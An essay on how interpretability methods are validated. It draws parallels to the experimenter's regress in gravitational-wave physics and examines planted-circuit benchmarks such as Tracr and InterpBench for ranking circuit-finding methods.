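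Pragmatists judge explanations by how well they support prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also describe a dispute between the realist and pragmatist views. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that an intervention on a model's activations can change its behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation may misdescribe how the model normally works. Defenders of one such method replied that its explanations still let them predict and manipulate the model. That reply can satisfy a pragmatist, but the dormant pathway should still concern a realist.

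The two positions are closer in practice than they may seem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the user's purpose, because someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less detail than someone who wants a safety guarantee. Pragmatists can't ignore ties between explanations, because two that agree on every tested input may disagree on new ones, and anyone relying on the prediction will then care which is right. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research orientations and still lists "Interpretation vs. Truth" as an open problem.

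### Explanatory virtues and compact proofs

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by asking which is the better explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the qualities that philosophers have thought make a theory more likely to be true, and call them explanatory virtues. They include accuracy, precise predictions, links between separate phenomena and appeals to general laws. The ones they consider most important for choosing are simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

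log(probability of the observed data given the explanation) − complexity.

Someone who can keep adding exceptions to absorb awkward results, at little cost, has an explanation that is easy to vary.

They compare several approaches and favour compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy on a task. Researchers score the proof on how high the bound is and how little computation it takes to check. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation and explains nothing about how the model works. A good explanation lets the proof skip most of those inputs and still guarantee nearly the same accuracy. The score therefore directly rewards both accuracy and simplicity in an explanation, and a useful bound generally requires a step-by-step account of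 the mechanism.

Proofs have another advantage in the two-copy network. A researcher measuring faithfulness can switch off B and ignore it, but a proof about the whole network has to account for B. Suppose 0 and 1 are equally common inputs. A proof that uses only the fact that A copies the input guarantees the right output when the input is 1. When the input is 0, the proof doesn't rule out that B is 1, which would make the output wrong, so it guarantees only 50% accuracy. A proof that covers both copies guarantees 100%.

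Like the certificates for image classifiers, compact proofs never give a false guarantee. A bad explanation only makes the guarantee weak or the proof slow. Their main limitation is that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. "Simple" is also ambiguous, since counting components and measuring description length can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle these choices at all, and ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node.

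### What would change their minds

A realist should abandon an explanation whose intermediate steps don't match the network's, even if all its outputs do. A pragmatist could keep using it until it failed on the questions she needed it for, or until random networks yielded explanations that scored just as well. On the virtues account, the usual reason to give up an explanation is that a rival is better, as when one compact proof guarantees higher accuracy than another for the same amount of computation.

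The general positions are harder to refute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers should reconsider mechanistic interpretability if someone argues convincingly that humans can't understand most of the important behaviour of these networks. A realist could still believe that a true algorithm exists, because such an argument would show only that it is beyond human understanding. The claim that the true algorithm is unique would fail if two incompatible algorithms, described at the same level of detail, matched a network at every layer and under every intervention. Researchers could look for such a pair in small networks, where they can intervene on any part.

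Pragmatism is partly a decision about what to value, so no experiment could fully refute it. But it would be much less attractive if explanations that passed their stated tests kept failing in slightly different uses. The virtues account is easier to test, since it holds only if explanations with qualities such as simplicity are more often true. If simple explanations were right no more often than complicated ones in networks with a known mechanism, simplicity would make explanations easier to understand but would not be evidence that they are true.

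## The experimenter's regress and the calibration reply

To find out whether simple explanations are more often true, or whether any other test of explanations works, researchers need some networks whose mechanism they already know. Without such networks, they end up trusting a method because its results look right, and trusting the results because the method produced them. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, described this circle in physics and called it the experimenter's regress. His main example was the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that general relativity predicts. He began studying it in 1972, long before anyone had reliably detected a wave.

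Collins set out the argument at length in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, gives a shorter version, which has roughly four steps:

1. Doing an experiment well takes skill, and experimenters can't put all of that skill into written instructions.
2. So a description of an experiment can't show whether the experimenters did it properly. The only reliable sign is that they got the right result.
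3. When scientists disagree about whether something exists, they also disagree about what the right result is.
4. So if a second team repeats the experiment and gets a different result, the results don't show which team made the mistake.

If this is correct, more results can't end the dispute by themselves. Usually the problem doesn't arise. Someone who copies a laser can see whether the copy works, because everyone agrees what a working laser does. But in the early 1970s, a detector that registered no gravitational waves could have been a good one with nothing to find or a bad one that missed them.

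Zuppone (2018), in *The Experimenters' Regress*, argues that Collins treated two problems as one. The first is a regress about skill: a second experiment checks the first only if someone did it well, and confirming that takes a further check, and so on. The second is a circle in which a detector is good if its results are correct, and its results are correct if the detector is good. The circle would remain even if every laboratory could copy a detector perfectly, since nobody would know whether any of the copies responded to the waves. The philosopher Uljana Feest drew a similar distinction between the two problems in 2016.

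### Joseph Weber's detectors

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built the first working detector, a large aluminium bar hung in a vacuum. A passing wave should make the bar vibrate very slightly, and crystals attached to it turned vibrations into an electrical signal. Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so Weber used two bars, one in Maryland and one in Illinois, and looked for peaks in both signals at once. In 1969 he reported about seven of these a day that he couldn't explain by chance.

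Physicists were sceptical. Allan Franklin of the University of Colorado later became one of Collins's main critics. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, puts Weber's rate at about a thousand times what calculations from general relativity suggested. But the signal also seemed to peak when the bar's most sensitive direction faced the centre of the galaxy, and this probably persuaded many of the other groups to build detectors. (The peak came every 24 hours. It should have come every 12, because the waves pass straight through the Earth, and it later disappeared.)

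Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and according to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, notes on Collins's chapter, Weber's critics found fault with five of them. Defenders could also explain the failures by revising their account of the waves. If the other detectors worked at different frequencies, for instance, the waves might occur only at Weber's. Deciding whose experiments were competent therefore also meant deciding what gravitational waves were like.

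Collins and Franklin agree that by about 1975 hardly any physicist believed Weber, but they explain this differently. According to *Paper 2* (Collins, 2016), the early negative results were ambivalent because they could mean either that there were no waves or that the experimenters lacked skill. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, then published the first unambivalent rejection, which seemed to prompt others to do the same. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary report of finding nothing "would have just sunk without trace".

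Franklin gives more weight to Weber's errors. Weber admitted that a programming mistake had produced false coincidences. His critics suspected him of adjusting the threshold for counting a peak until he got the most impressive result, and a computer simulation showed that this could produce a signal where none existed. Weber also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart.

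The four-hour mistake seems especially damaging. A real wave would reach both detectors at almost the same time, so the correct number of excess coincidences in those data was zero. Weber had accidentally tested his method on a case with a known answer and got it wrong. The test required no assumptions about what gravitational waves look like, because no gravitational wave of any form could have caused those coincidences.

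Franklin's own history also gives Collins some support. In 1976 Weber published data meant to show that his signal didn't depend on the threshold. Franklin reports that nobody tried to answer this, and that the paper received 14 citations, three of them from Weber, compared with 149 for one of Weber's 1970 papers. Physicists stopped arguing before they had answered every point, though by then they had good reasons to stop.

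### Calibration

Franklin replied to Collins in 1994 and restated the reply in *Experiment in Physics* (1998). He argues, in effect, that the disputed result is not the only sign of a good instrument. Experimenters can calibrate the instrument by testing it on a known case before trusting it on unknown ones. For example, someone with a new spectrometer can check that it reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen.

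Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Neither Weber nor critics using his method of analysis could detect such pulses. The critics had also exchanged data and programs to check one another's work. Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgement, even though they had no formal rule for how many errors should lead them to reject a claim.

Collins had already objected to this argument in his 1985 book. He wrote that calibration assumes "near identity of effect between the surrogate signal and the unknown signal". This hardly matters with hydrogen, since the spectrometer will then measure other light. But a pulse applied to one end of a metal bar is very different from a wave passing through all of it. In *Paper 3*, a later summary of the chapter, Collins says that Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected such pulses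 as a test.

Weber did partly argue along these lines. He had conceded that his critics' analysis method was better at finding short pulses, and in 1976 he inferred that real gravitational waves must come in longer ones. By then physicists had already tested several ways the artificial signals might be misleading.

| How real waves might differ from the test pulses | What physicists did | What came of it |
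|---|---|---|
| They might last longer, which would suit Weber's analysis | Searched for longer pulses, and ran Weber's analysis on the critics' data | No sign of waves |
| They might release energy already stored in the bar | Fed in pulses too weak to register for two months, then trains of five stronger ones | The weak pulses stayed undetectable, and the strong ones showed no amplification |
| They act on the whole bar at once | Moved a mass near the bar, so that its gravity pulled on the bar | Collins thinks Weber could have rejected this too, because the pull of a nearby mass isn't a wave |

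Some invented numbers show how much depends on the resemblance. Suppose a detector that responds to waves would still miss them 5% of the time, a detector that doesn't respond always reports nothing, and there are no false alarms. When every detector reports nothing, the odds against Weber's waves are multiplied by

1 ÷ P(every detector reports nothing, if the waves exist).

If each of six detectors has an independent 50% chance of responding, one null result gives a factor of 1.9 and six give 48. If instead all six respond when real waves resemble the test pulses and none responds when they don't, and the chance of a resemblance is 50%, one null result still gives 1.9 but six give only 2.0. A mismatch would make all six fail together, so a seventh detector of the same kind would hardly help.

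The critics needed to make a mismatch less likely, and the experiments in the table did that. They seem to me the best part of Franklin's case, better than the calibration itself. Collins could rightly say that a determined critic will always find another possible difference, but each new difference has to explain why Weber's detector picked up the waves and six others didn't.

Physicists can occasionally do without an artificial signal. *Doing Much About Nothing* (Franklin, 2004) discusses the Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for a shift in a pattern of light and dark bands. The aether theory predicted a shift of about 20 divisions on the apparatus's adjusting screw, and the experimenters could read changes of three or four, so they would have seen the predicted effect. This works only when a theory predicts the size of the effect.

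Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, argue that the dispute repeats an ancient one about scepticism. The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus pointed out that anyone who sets up a standard of truth needs an earlier standard to justify it, and so on without end. Godin and Gingras recommend the answer of the mitigated sceptics, who gave up on certainty but still thought some conclusions more reasonable than others. On that view, the regress shows that no experiment can force agreement, but the physicists of 1975 may still have had good grounds for agreeing.

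Collins might accept much of this. He complains that Franklin misreads him as calling Weber's critics irrational. They still dispute whether scientific reasons were enough to end the argument. Collins points out that physicists also judged experiments by their colleagues' reputations, universities and even nationalities. But Feiten notes that people may use such criteria even when scientific ones are available.

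### Signals hidden from the analysts

LIGO, a pair of American observatories, looks for gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the length of four-kilometre arms. Its physicists test the detectors with artificial signals, produced by moving the mirrors as a wave would. In a blind injection, a few people do this secretly. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes the rules of one such exercise. The analysts knew the data might contain a few hidden signals, but learned whether it did only after the search.

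Keeping test pulses secret prevents the kind of adjustment that critics suspected in Weber's case. An analyst who knows when a pulse arrives can change the threshold until the program finds it. Blind injection also tests people's decisions about what to discard and when to announce a discovery.

One early test exposed a weakness in those decisions. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), the organisers had planted a signal during a period of ground vibration at one site. Following their rules for removing unreliable data, the analysts discarded the whole period, including the signal. They planned to search the discarded data later, but the organisers revealed the signal's details before that search, so nobody learned whether the analysts would have recognised it on their own.

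The next test went better. On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a fake signal that looked like a neutron star spiralling into a black hole. Physicists nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from Canis Major. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that it was louder than every coincidence of its type that the analysts found after shifting one detector's data in time. They deliberately introduced the kind of offset that Weber had introduced by mistake, because no real wave can line up across shifted data and any coincidences that remain show how often noise produces a false one. Fairhurst recounts in *The Big Dog “GW event”!* that the collaboration had approved a paper announcing the discovery before its managers revealed that the signal was fake.

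The analysts had noticed some oddities in the Big Dog while trying to reconstruct its source. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, traces some of them to slightly outdated software the organisers used to make the fake signal. So the fake didn't quite match what the analysts expected of a real signal, even though the field has a precise theory of what real signals look like. Blinding the analysts doesn't fix this, because the organisers still have to choose the shape of the signal.

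Organisers also have to keep track of what they plant. A later search of LIGO's data from the run that began in 2005 found what first appeared to be two neutron stars merging. *GW070605* (2026) reports that it was an undisclosed injection.

Collins followed the blind injections too. He argues that even these data weren't decisive by themselves, because the analysis rested on assumptions that nobody could prove and physicists still had to agree on what the data meant. In September 2015 LIGO recorded a signal that mainstream physicists accept as a real gravitational wave. Collins thinks physicists can now judge whether an experiment was competent by whether it gives the accepted results, which Weber and his critics couldn't do because they had no accepted results.

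### Circuit finders and their answer key

Collins and Franklin argued about physics, but a similar circle seems to arise in interpretability. Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have written programs that search for circuits automatically. To test these programs, they have often compared the output with circuits that people had already found, such as the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described for the Mary-and-John sentences (the indirect object identification task). Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, describe such circuits as laborious to find and "possibly unreliable".

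Suppose a program searches the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and returns 24 of them (the program and its results are invented).

| | In the human-found circuit | Not in it |
|---|---|---|
| In the program's circuit | 18 | 6 |
| Not in the program's circuit | 8 | 112 |

The program recovered 18 of the 26 heads in the human-found circuit (69%), and those 18 make up 75% of the 24 heads it chose. Chance doesn't explain this overlap, since 24 heads picked at random would include only about four of the 26. But the two circuits differ on 14 heads, with eight only in the human-found circuit and six only in the program's. For each of these heads, either the program or Wang and colleagues could be wrong. That leaves 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways to decide which of the 14 belong, and the program's score is the same for all of them.

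People usually report the score as the program's accuracy, which assumes that the human-found circuit is right. If people overlooked a head, a better program would score lower for finding it. Something similar happened with the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues examined, where search methods appeared to make mistakes because the reference circuit didn't match the type of ablation. They could identify the problem because they knew how that network worked, which nobody knows about GPT-2 small.

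Agreement can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by replacing activations and watching the output change, and the automatic programs work in much the same way. Both may overlook a head that has a backup, and their shared mistake then counts as a success in the score. The six detectors have the same problem, since they all depend on one assumption. Comparing more programs of the same type with the same key wouldn't reveal the mistake.

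Franklin's approach offers a partial defence of the human-found circuit. Wang and colleagues also looked at what the heads attend to and what they copy, so they had several kinds of evidence. Researchers could examine each of the 14 disputed heads in the same way and would probably settle some of them. But they would then be relying on their own reading of attention patterns, and would need evidence that such readings are usually right.

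The part of Collins's argument about skill matters much less here, because researchers can copy a network and its test code exactly. A second team can repeat an experiment without learning any special skill, which removes most of the regress that Zuppone separated from the circle. But if a program picks out the wrong heads, everyone who reruns it will get the same wrong heads. The remaining problem, which Gupta and colleagues describe, is that researchers can validate a way of checking circuits only by seeing whether it tells true circuits from false ones, and they don't know the true circuits of the models they care about.

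### What a planted mechanism must satisfy

Researchers can break the circle by planting a mechanism in a network, as LIGO's organisers planted signals, and seeing whether a method finds it. They need to know the answer before the test and record it in enough detail to settle disagreements. For example, "somewhere in the middle layers" is too vague to settle which of two lists of attention heads is right. For circuits, they should also specify the type of ablation.

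Researchers also need a guarantee of the answer that doesn't come from the method they are testing. A compiled transformer provides one, because software computes its weights from a written program. If researchers instead train a network to adopt a chosen circuit, they have to check that the training worked. If they check it with the same interventions that circuit finders use, the test is again partly circular, although they still have the training as separate evidence.

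Finally, the planted mechanism has to resemble the mechanisms in ordinary networks, or a method's success on the planted one will be weak evidence that it works on the others. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero, which is very unlike a trained network. Testing a method on more compiled transformers wouldn't remove this doubt. It would help more to identify particular differences that might matter and test them one at a time, as Weber's critics did.

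Blind tests stop people from adjusting a method until it finds what they know is there, though blindness isn't necessary for breaking the experimenter's regress. Some alignment researchers run blind auditing games, in which teams look for a behaviour that others have trained into a language model. As with LIGO's injections, the test is better if there may be nothing to find, because a method that reports a circuit in every network would get a perfect score if every network contained one.

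It is hard to build a network whose mechanism is firmly guaranteed and that also closely resembles ordinary networks. Designers can be surest of a mechanism when they set the weights themselves, but ordinary networks get their weights from training, which nobody controls in that much detail.

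## Transformers built to contain a known circuit

The surest way to know how a transformer works is to write the algorithm first and compute the weights from it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this. Just as an ordinary compiler turns readable code into machine instructions, Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the network computes.

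### A program for the share of x's

The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021 for describing transformer computations. A RASP variable is a list with one value for each position in the input. For the input "xacx", the built-in variable `tokens` is x, a, c, x and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3.

A program can change each value in a list separately, for instance by tripling the indices 0, 1, 2, 3 to get 0, 3, 6, 9. In a transformer, feed-forward modules do this. A program can also move information between positions, as attention heads do. To do so, the program first builds a selector, a grid of yes-or-no entries that shows which positions each position draws on, and then averages the values at the selected positions.

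Three lines are enough to compute what fraction of the tokens so far are x's:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line puts a 1 wherever the token is an x and a 0 everywhere else. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions.

| | x | a | c | x |
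|---|---|---|---|---|
| `indices` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the last position, for example, the program averages 1, 0, 0 and 1 and gets 1/2.

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It traces the program and draws a graph of which variables depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.
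2. It works out which values each variable could take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are both limited. With up to four tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately. An operation on single values becomes a feed-forward module, which often acts as a lookup table, and a selection followed by an average becomes an attention head.
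4. It assigns these pieces to layers, so that every piece comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the list of numbers that the transformer keeps at each position, and joins the pieces into a whole model.
6. It writes the result out as the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

The compiled network for the x program has two layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. The first attention part does nothing and is there only because the design requires one. The first feed-forward part computes `is_x`, the second attention part computes `frac_prevs`, and the second feed-forward part does nothing.

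An attention head spreads its attention in proportion to the exponentials of its scores, so it can't exclude a position completely. Tracr gets very close by multiplying the scores by 100, which leaves almost no attention for positions the program didn't select. Every input also begins with a special start token, which a head attends to when the program selects nothing else.

The network keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, including one for each possible token, one for each index, and a constant 1 that the feed-forward modules use. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. At the end, only four numbers are nonzero at the position of the "a" in "xacx": the ones for the token a and index 1, the constant, and `frac_prevs`, which is 1/2.

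### What compiled transformers lack

Anyone who printed those 14 numbers with their labels could read off how the network works. That makes it convenient for checking interpretability methods, but a poor imitation of a trained network. Most of its weights are zero, and every variable has its own direction in every layer, even in layers that don't use it. Compiled networks have no superposition, the overlap between feature directions that seems to let trained networks store more features than they have dimensions.

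Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include. RASP programs return definite answers, while a language model gives probabilities for the next token, and its circuits often make some tokens only slightly more or less likely.

A method might succeed on compiled transformers only because their features are neatly separated. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a minimum requirement. They add that some methods might rely on properties that trained networks have and compiled ones lack, in which case failing the test would also be weaker evidence against the method.

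To narrow the gap, they tried compressing compiled networks. They trained a matrix W that squeezes the numbers at each position into a smaller space whenever the network writes them, and expands them again whenever it reads them. All the other weights stayed fixed. Training minimised

loss = error in the final output + sum over layers of (original layer output − compressed layer output)².

The second term was there to keep the compressed network computing its answer in the same way as the original.

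For the x program, 6 dimensions worked about as well as the original 14. With 8 dimensions, the parts the program needs, such as `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly kept separate directions. The numbers for the tokens a, b and c disappeared, since the program only checks whether a token is an x. The numbers for the positions shared directions, so the compressed network had some superposition.

Compression worked less well on a program that sorts numbers by working out where each one should go and then moving it there. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The original used a separate dimension for each possible destination, while the compressed network seemed to store the destination as a single number that was larger for positions further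 along.

Even though the experimenters trained only one matrix and penalised every departure from the original, the network learned a different way to do part of the task. Lindner and colleagues saw this as a clue to how networks tend to represent things, but it also meant that the compiler's labels no longer exactly described what the network computed. The compressed networks weren't very realistic either, because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, components that were entirely zero before compression are still there afterwards.

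### Training a network around a circuit

Researchers can also train an ordinary untrained transformer to adopt a chosen circuit. Geiger and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2022, called interchange intervention training (IIT). It uses a high-level model H, the circuit researchers want, and a low-level model L, the transformer they are training. Researchers decide in advance which part of L should play the role of each variable in H.

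Each training step uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. The experimenters pick a variable V in H, run H on b, and replace V with the value it would have on s. They do the same to the matching part of L, written Π(V), and penalise L if the two outputs differ:

Interchange intervention training (IIT) trains a network L to match a known high-level model H under corresponding interventions. For each pair of inputs (b, s), H runs on b with its variable V set to the value it takes on s. L also runs on b, with the activations Π(V) that correspond to V taken from its run on s. The IIT loss measures the difference between the two outputs, summed over the pairs.

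Suppose b is "xacx", s is "aaaa" and V is `is_x`. On "aaaa", `is_x` is 0 at every position, so H now outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, even though its input contains two x's. If L still outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, it must be counting x's outside the part assigned to `is_x`, which the penalty discourages.

IIT never intervenes on the parts of L that have no role in the circuit, so they can affect the output without raising the IIT loss. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three parts, only one of which belongs to the circuit. In an invented version of this network, part A is the circuit and computes 3x + 2, part B computes x, part C computes −x, and the output is the sum of all three. B and C cancel, so every answer is right. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, replacing A's value gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the circuit predicts, and the IIT loss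 is zero. But replacing B's value gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when changing a part outside the circuit should leave the answer at 5.

If a circuit finder reported B as part of the mechanism, the answer key would count this as a mistake, although B really does affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, and call the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). It also replaces a part U that lies outside the circuit, and penalises any departure from the correct answer for the base, y_b:

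strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss( y_b, L on b with U from s ).

In the example, squared error would give a penalty of (5 − 8)² = 9 when B is replaced. A third term rewards the network for giving the right answer when there is no intervention.

In networks trained with plain IIT, replacing components outside the circuit often changed the output. In the 16 main SIIT networks, which were trained with the extra penalty, replacing an outside component never changed the output for more than 9% of inputs, and for nearly all of these components it had no measurable effect.

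However, the answer key can include components that barely matter. For one program, which returns its input unchanged, the effects of the circuit's components ranged from 0% to 100%, so at least one listed component evidently had almost no effect. A method that left it out would score lower for what seems to be a reasonable decision.

### InterpBench and its realism

InterpBench is a collection of 86 networks that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. Of these, 85 implement the circuits of compiled Tracr programs for tasks such as detecting spam keywords or removing repeated tokens. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection. The last network contains a simplified, three-step version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Most networks took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor.

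The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, because compiled networks usually need only one or two. This leaves spare heads outside the circuit, which can be used to test whether a circuit-finding method correctly excludes them.

To test whether the networks with planted circuits were realistic, they also trained "natural" networks on the same tasks in the usual way, without specifying a circuit. For the x program, they used KL divergence to compare the distributions of weights in the two kinds of network. They then ran a circuit finder on each kind, replaced everything it left out of the circuit with averages, and recorded how accuracy changed as they made the finder stricter. If a planted network is realistic, its accuracy should change in the same way as the natural network's.

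| Network | Difference in weights from the natural network (0 is best) | Correlation of accuracy with the natural network (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Both kinds of training produced much more realistic networks than the compiler did. Plain IIT did slightly better than SIIT on both tests, so the strict penalty may make networks a little less realistic. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support any strong claim, and the correlations are averages over only five tasks.

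The tests also set a modest standard. The natural networks are tiny transformers, each trained on one small algorithmic task, so a network can resemble them and still be very different from GPT-2. Similar weights don't guarantee a similar mechanism, and the second test relies on a single circuit finder.

In the planted Mary-and-John network, replacing a typical component of the circuit changed the answer 99% of the time. In GPT-2 small, replacing a typical component of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found changed the answer only about 1.4% of the time. The comparison is uneven because each step of the planted circuit has a whole layer assigned to it. But a circuit in which almost every part is necessary should be much easier to find than one with as many backups as GPT-2's.

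### Ranking the circuit finders

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare five methods. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose replacement makes little difference. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour. They tested two versions of it, one that masks whole components and one that masks connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing every connection at once. EAP with integrated gradients adds up gradients at several points between the original activation and its replacement, which usually gives a better estimate.

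The score was the chance that a method rates a true connection above a false one, as it was for the planted network in MIB. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. The last column is the chance that ACDC scores higher on a randomly chosen network than the other method does on another randomly chosen network, so 0.5 would mean no advantage.

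| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

An earlier evaluation, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, could not separate ACDC from subnetwork probing. More reliable ground truth and more networks made the difference on components clear. Comparing five methods in pairs takes ten tests, so some small p-values could arise by chance. After the usual correction, which multiplies each p-value by ten, 0.0004 becomes 0.004 and is still convincing, but 0.028 becomes 0.28 and is not.

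The result for components is less clear. That version of subnetwork probing chooses components but is scored on connections, so Gupta and colleagues converted its choices by counting a connection as included whenever both of its ends were. Suppose the true circuit runs from A to B and from B to C. If the network also has a connection straight from A to C, a method that correctly chooses A, B and C will have that connection included too, and the score will count it as a false positive. The version that chooses connections doesn't have this problem, and it came much closer to ACDC. Some of the well-known difference between subnetwork probing and ACDC may therefore come from the conversion.

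ACDC wasn't always best. Every method except EAP beat it on a program that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, and nobody has explained why.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The strict training is good evidence that the planted circuits exist, but it relies on interchange interventions. ACDC also intervenes on the network, so testing ACDC on these circuits is partly circular.

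There are signs that the training affects which methods do well. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks until every intervention gave the right answer. Small gradients would hurt EAP and subnetwork probing, which depend on them, but not ACDC. EAP with integrated gradients still did well, so small gradients can't be a problem for every gradient-based method. Gradient-based methods might do much better on ordinary networks, which haven't been trained this way.

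Gupta and colleagues also tested the circuits with other kinds of ablation. Replacing outside components one at a time with their averages had almost no effect, but replacing them with zeros sometimes had a large one. In a program that compares how many opening and closing brackets have appeared so far, zeroing at least half of the outside components, one at a time, changed the output about three-quarters of the time or more. They admit that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The strict penalty allows an outside component to add a constant, which zeroing the component would remove.

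A tougher test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages at the same time. Of the 14 programs that sort inputs into categories, 11 still gave the right answer at least 80% of the time. The two that output numbers did worse. The bracket program was right 52.5% of the time, and the x program never was.

For those two programs, an answer counts as right if it is within 0.05 of the original. With wider tolerances, the x program gets 28.9% of answers right at 0.1, 84.1% at 0.25 and 98.9% at 0.5. But the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so a network that always output 0.5 would be within 0.5 every time.

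Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing so many components at once puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. That is a reasonable explanation when the replacements are zeros. It seems weaker when they are averages, because the strict penalty is supposed to make components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs, and replacing a constant with its average changes nothing. At least in the x program, the components outside the circuit seem to matter together.

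The training procedure may have allowed this. For the 16 main networks, it replaced only one component outside the circuit at a time, so two components that backed each other up could go unpenalized. For the 69 networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues tried to discourage such backups by giving each outside component a 50% chance of being chosen at each step and replacing all the chosen ones together. Their ranking of circuit finders, however, comes from the 16 earlier networks.

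Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only inputs like those in training. A component outside the circuit that is constant on short strings of a, b, c and x may behave differently on other inputs. The training also assigned variables to whole attention heads without specifying what happens inside them, so the known circuit can't be used to check claims about parts of a head.

The networks also perform only one task each. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, and a circuit finder has to separate the ones that matter for the task being studied from the rest. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders on InterpBench because its networks have too few features for the results to mean much. They suggest planting many circuits in one network to make it more realistic.

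### When the program is known but the description isn't fixed

Even when the program is known, some questions about the mechanism may have no single answer. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) used Tracr to compile two programs that detect an A followed by a B. The compiler gives the completed detection its own variable. When that variable was included, a weighted sum of the network's variables predicted the detector's output perfectly, so the computation looked additive, with each variable contributing separately.

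Erramilli then used only the variables that exist before the detection, which record the current and previous tokens. A weighted sum of these explained only about half of the variation. Adding products of pairs, such as "the previous token is A" times "the current token is B", made the prediction perfect again, so the same computation now looked like an interaction between two variables.

The network's output also depended on the products. Deleting the detector's values just before the output ruined the answers. Erramilli recovered about 55% of the output's variation by restoring those values from a weighted sum, and all of it by using the products.

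If one method yields an interaction and another yields separate contributions, both results can be correct for the same program. To judge such results, an answer key has to specify which variables an explanation may use.

### Whether rankings carry over

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method which fails on such small networks won't work on the most advanced language models. This assumes that planted networks are easier in every respect, which the tiny gradients give reason to doubt. EAP came last of the five methods on InterpBench, yet when Mueller and colleagues tested it on the Mary-and-John task, its circuits closely matched the behaviour of both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1. This doesn't prove that EAP found the true circuit in either model, but InterpBench alone is a poor reason to dismiss the method.

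Mueller and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison of rankings. They trained their planted Mary-and-John network following the InterpBench approach, and they report scores for ten methods on that network, on GPT-2 small and on Qwen-2.5, a small model from Alibaba. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Calculated from their scores on the same task, it is about 0.65 between the planted network and Qwen-2.5, and about zero between the planted network and GPT-2 small.

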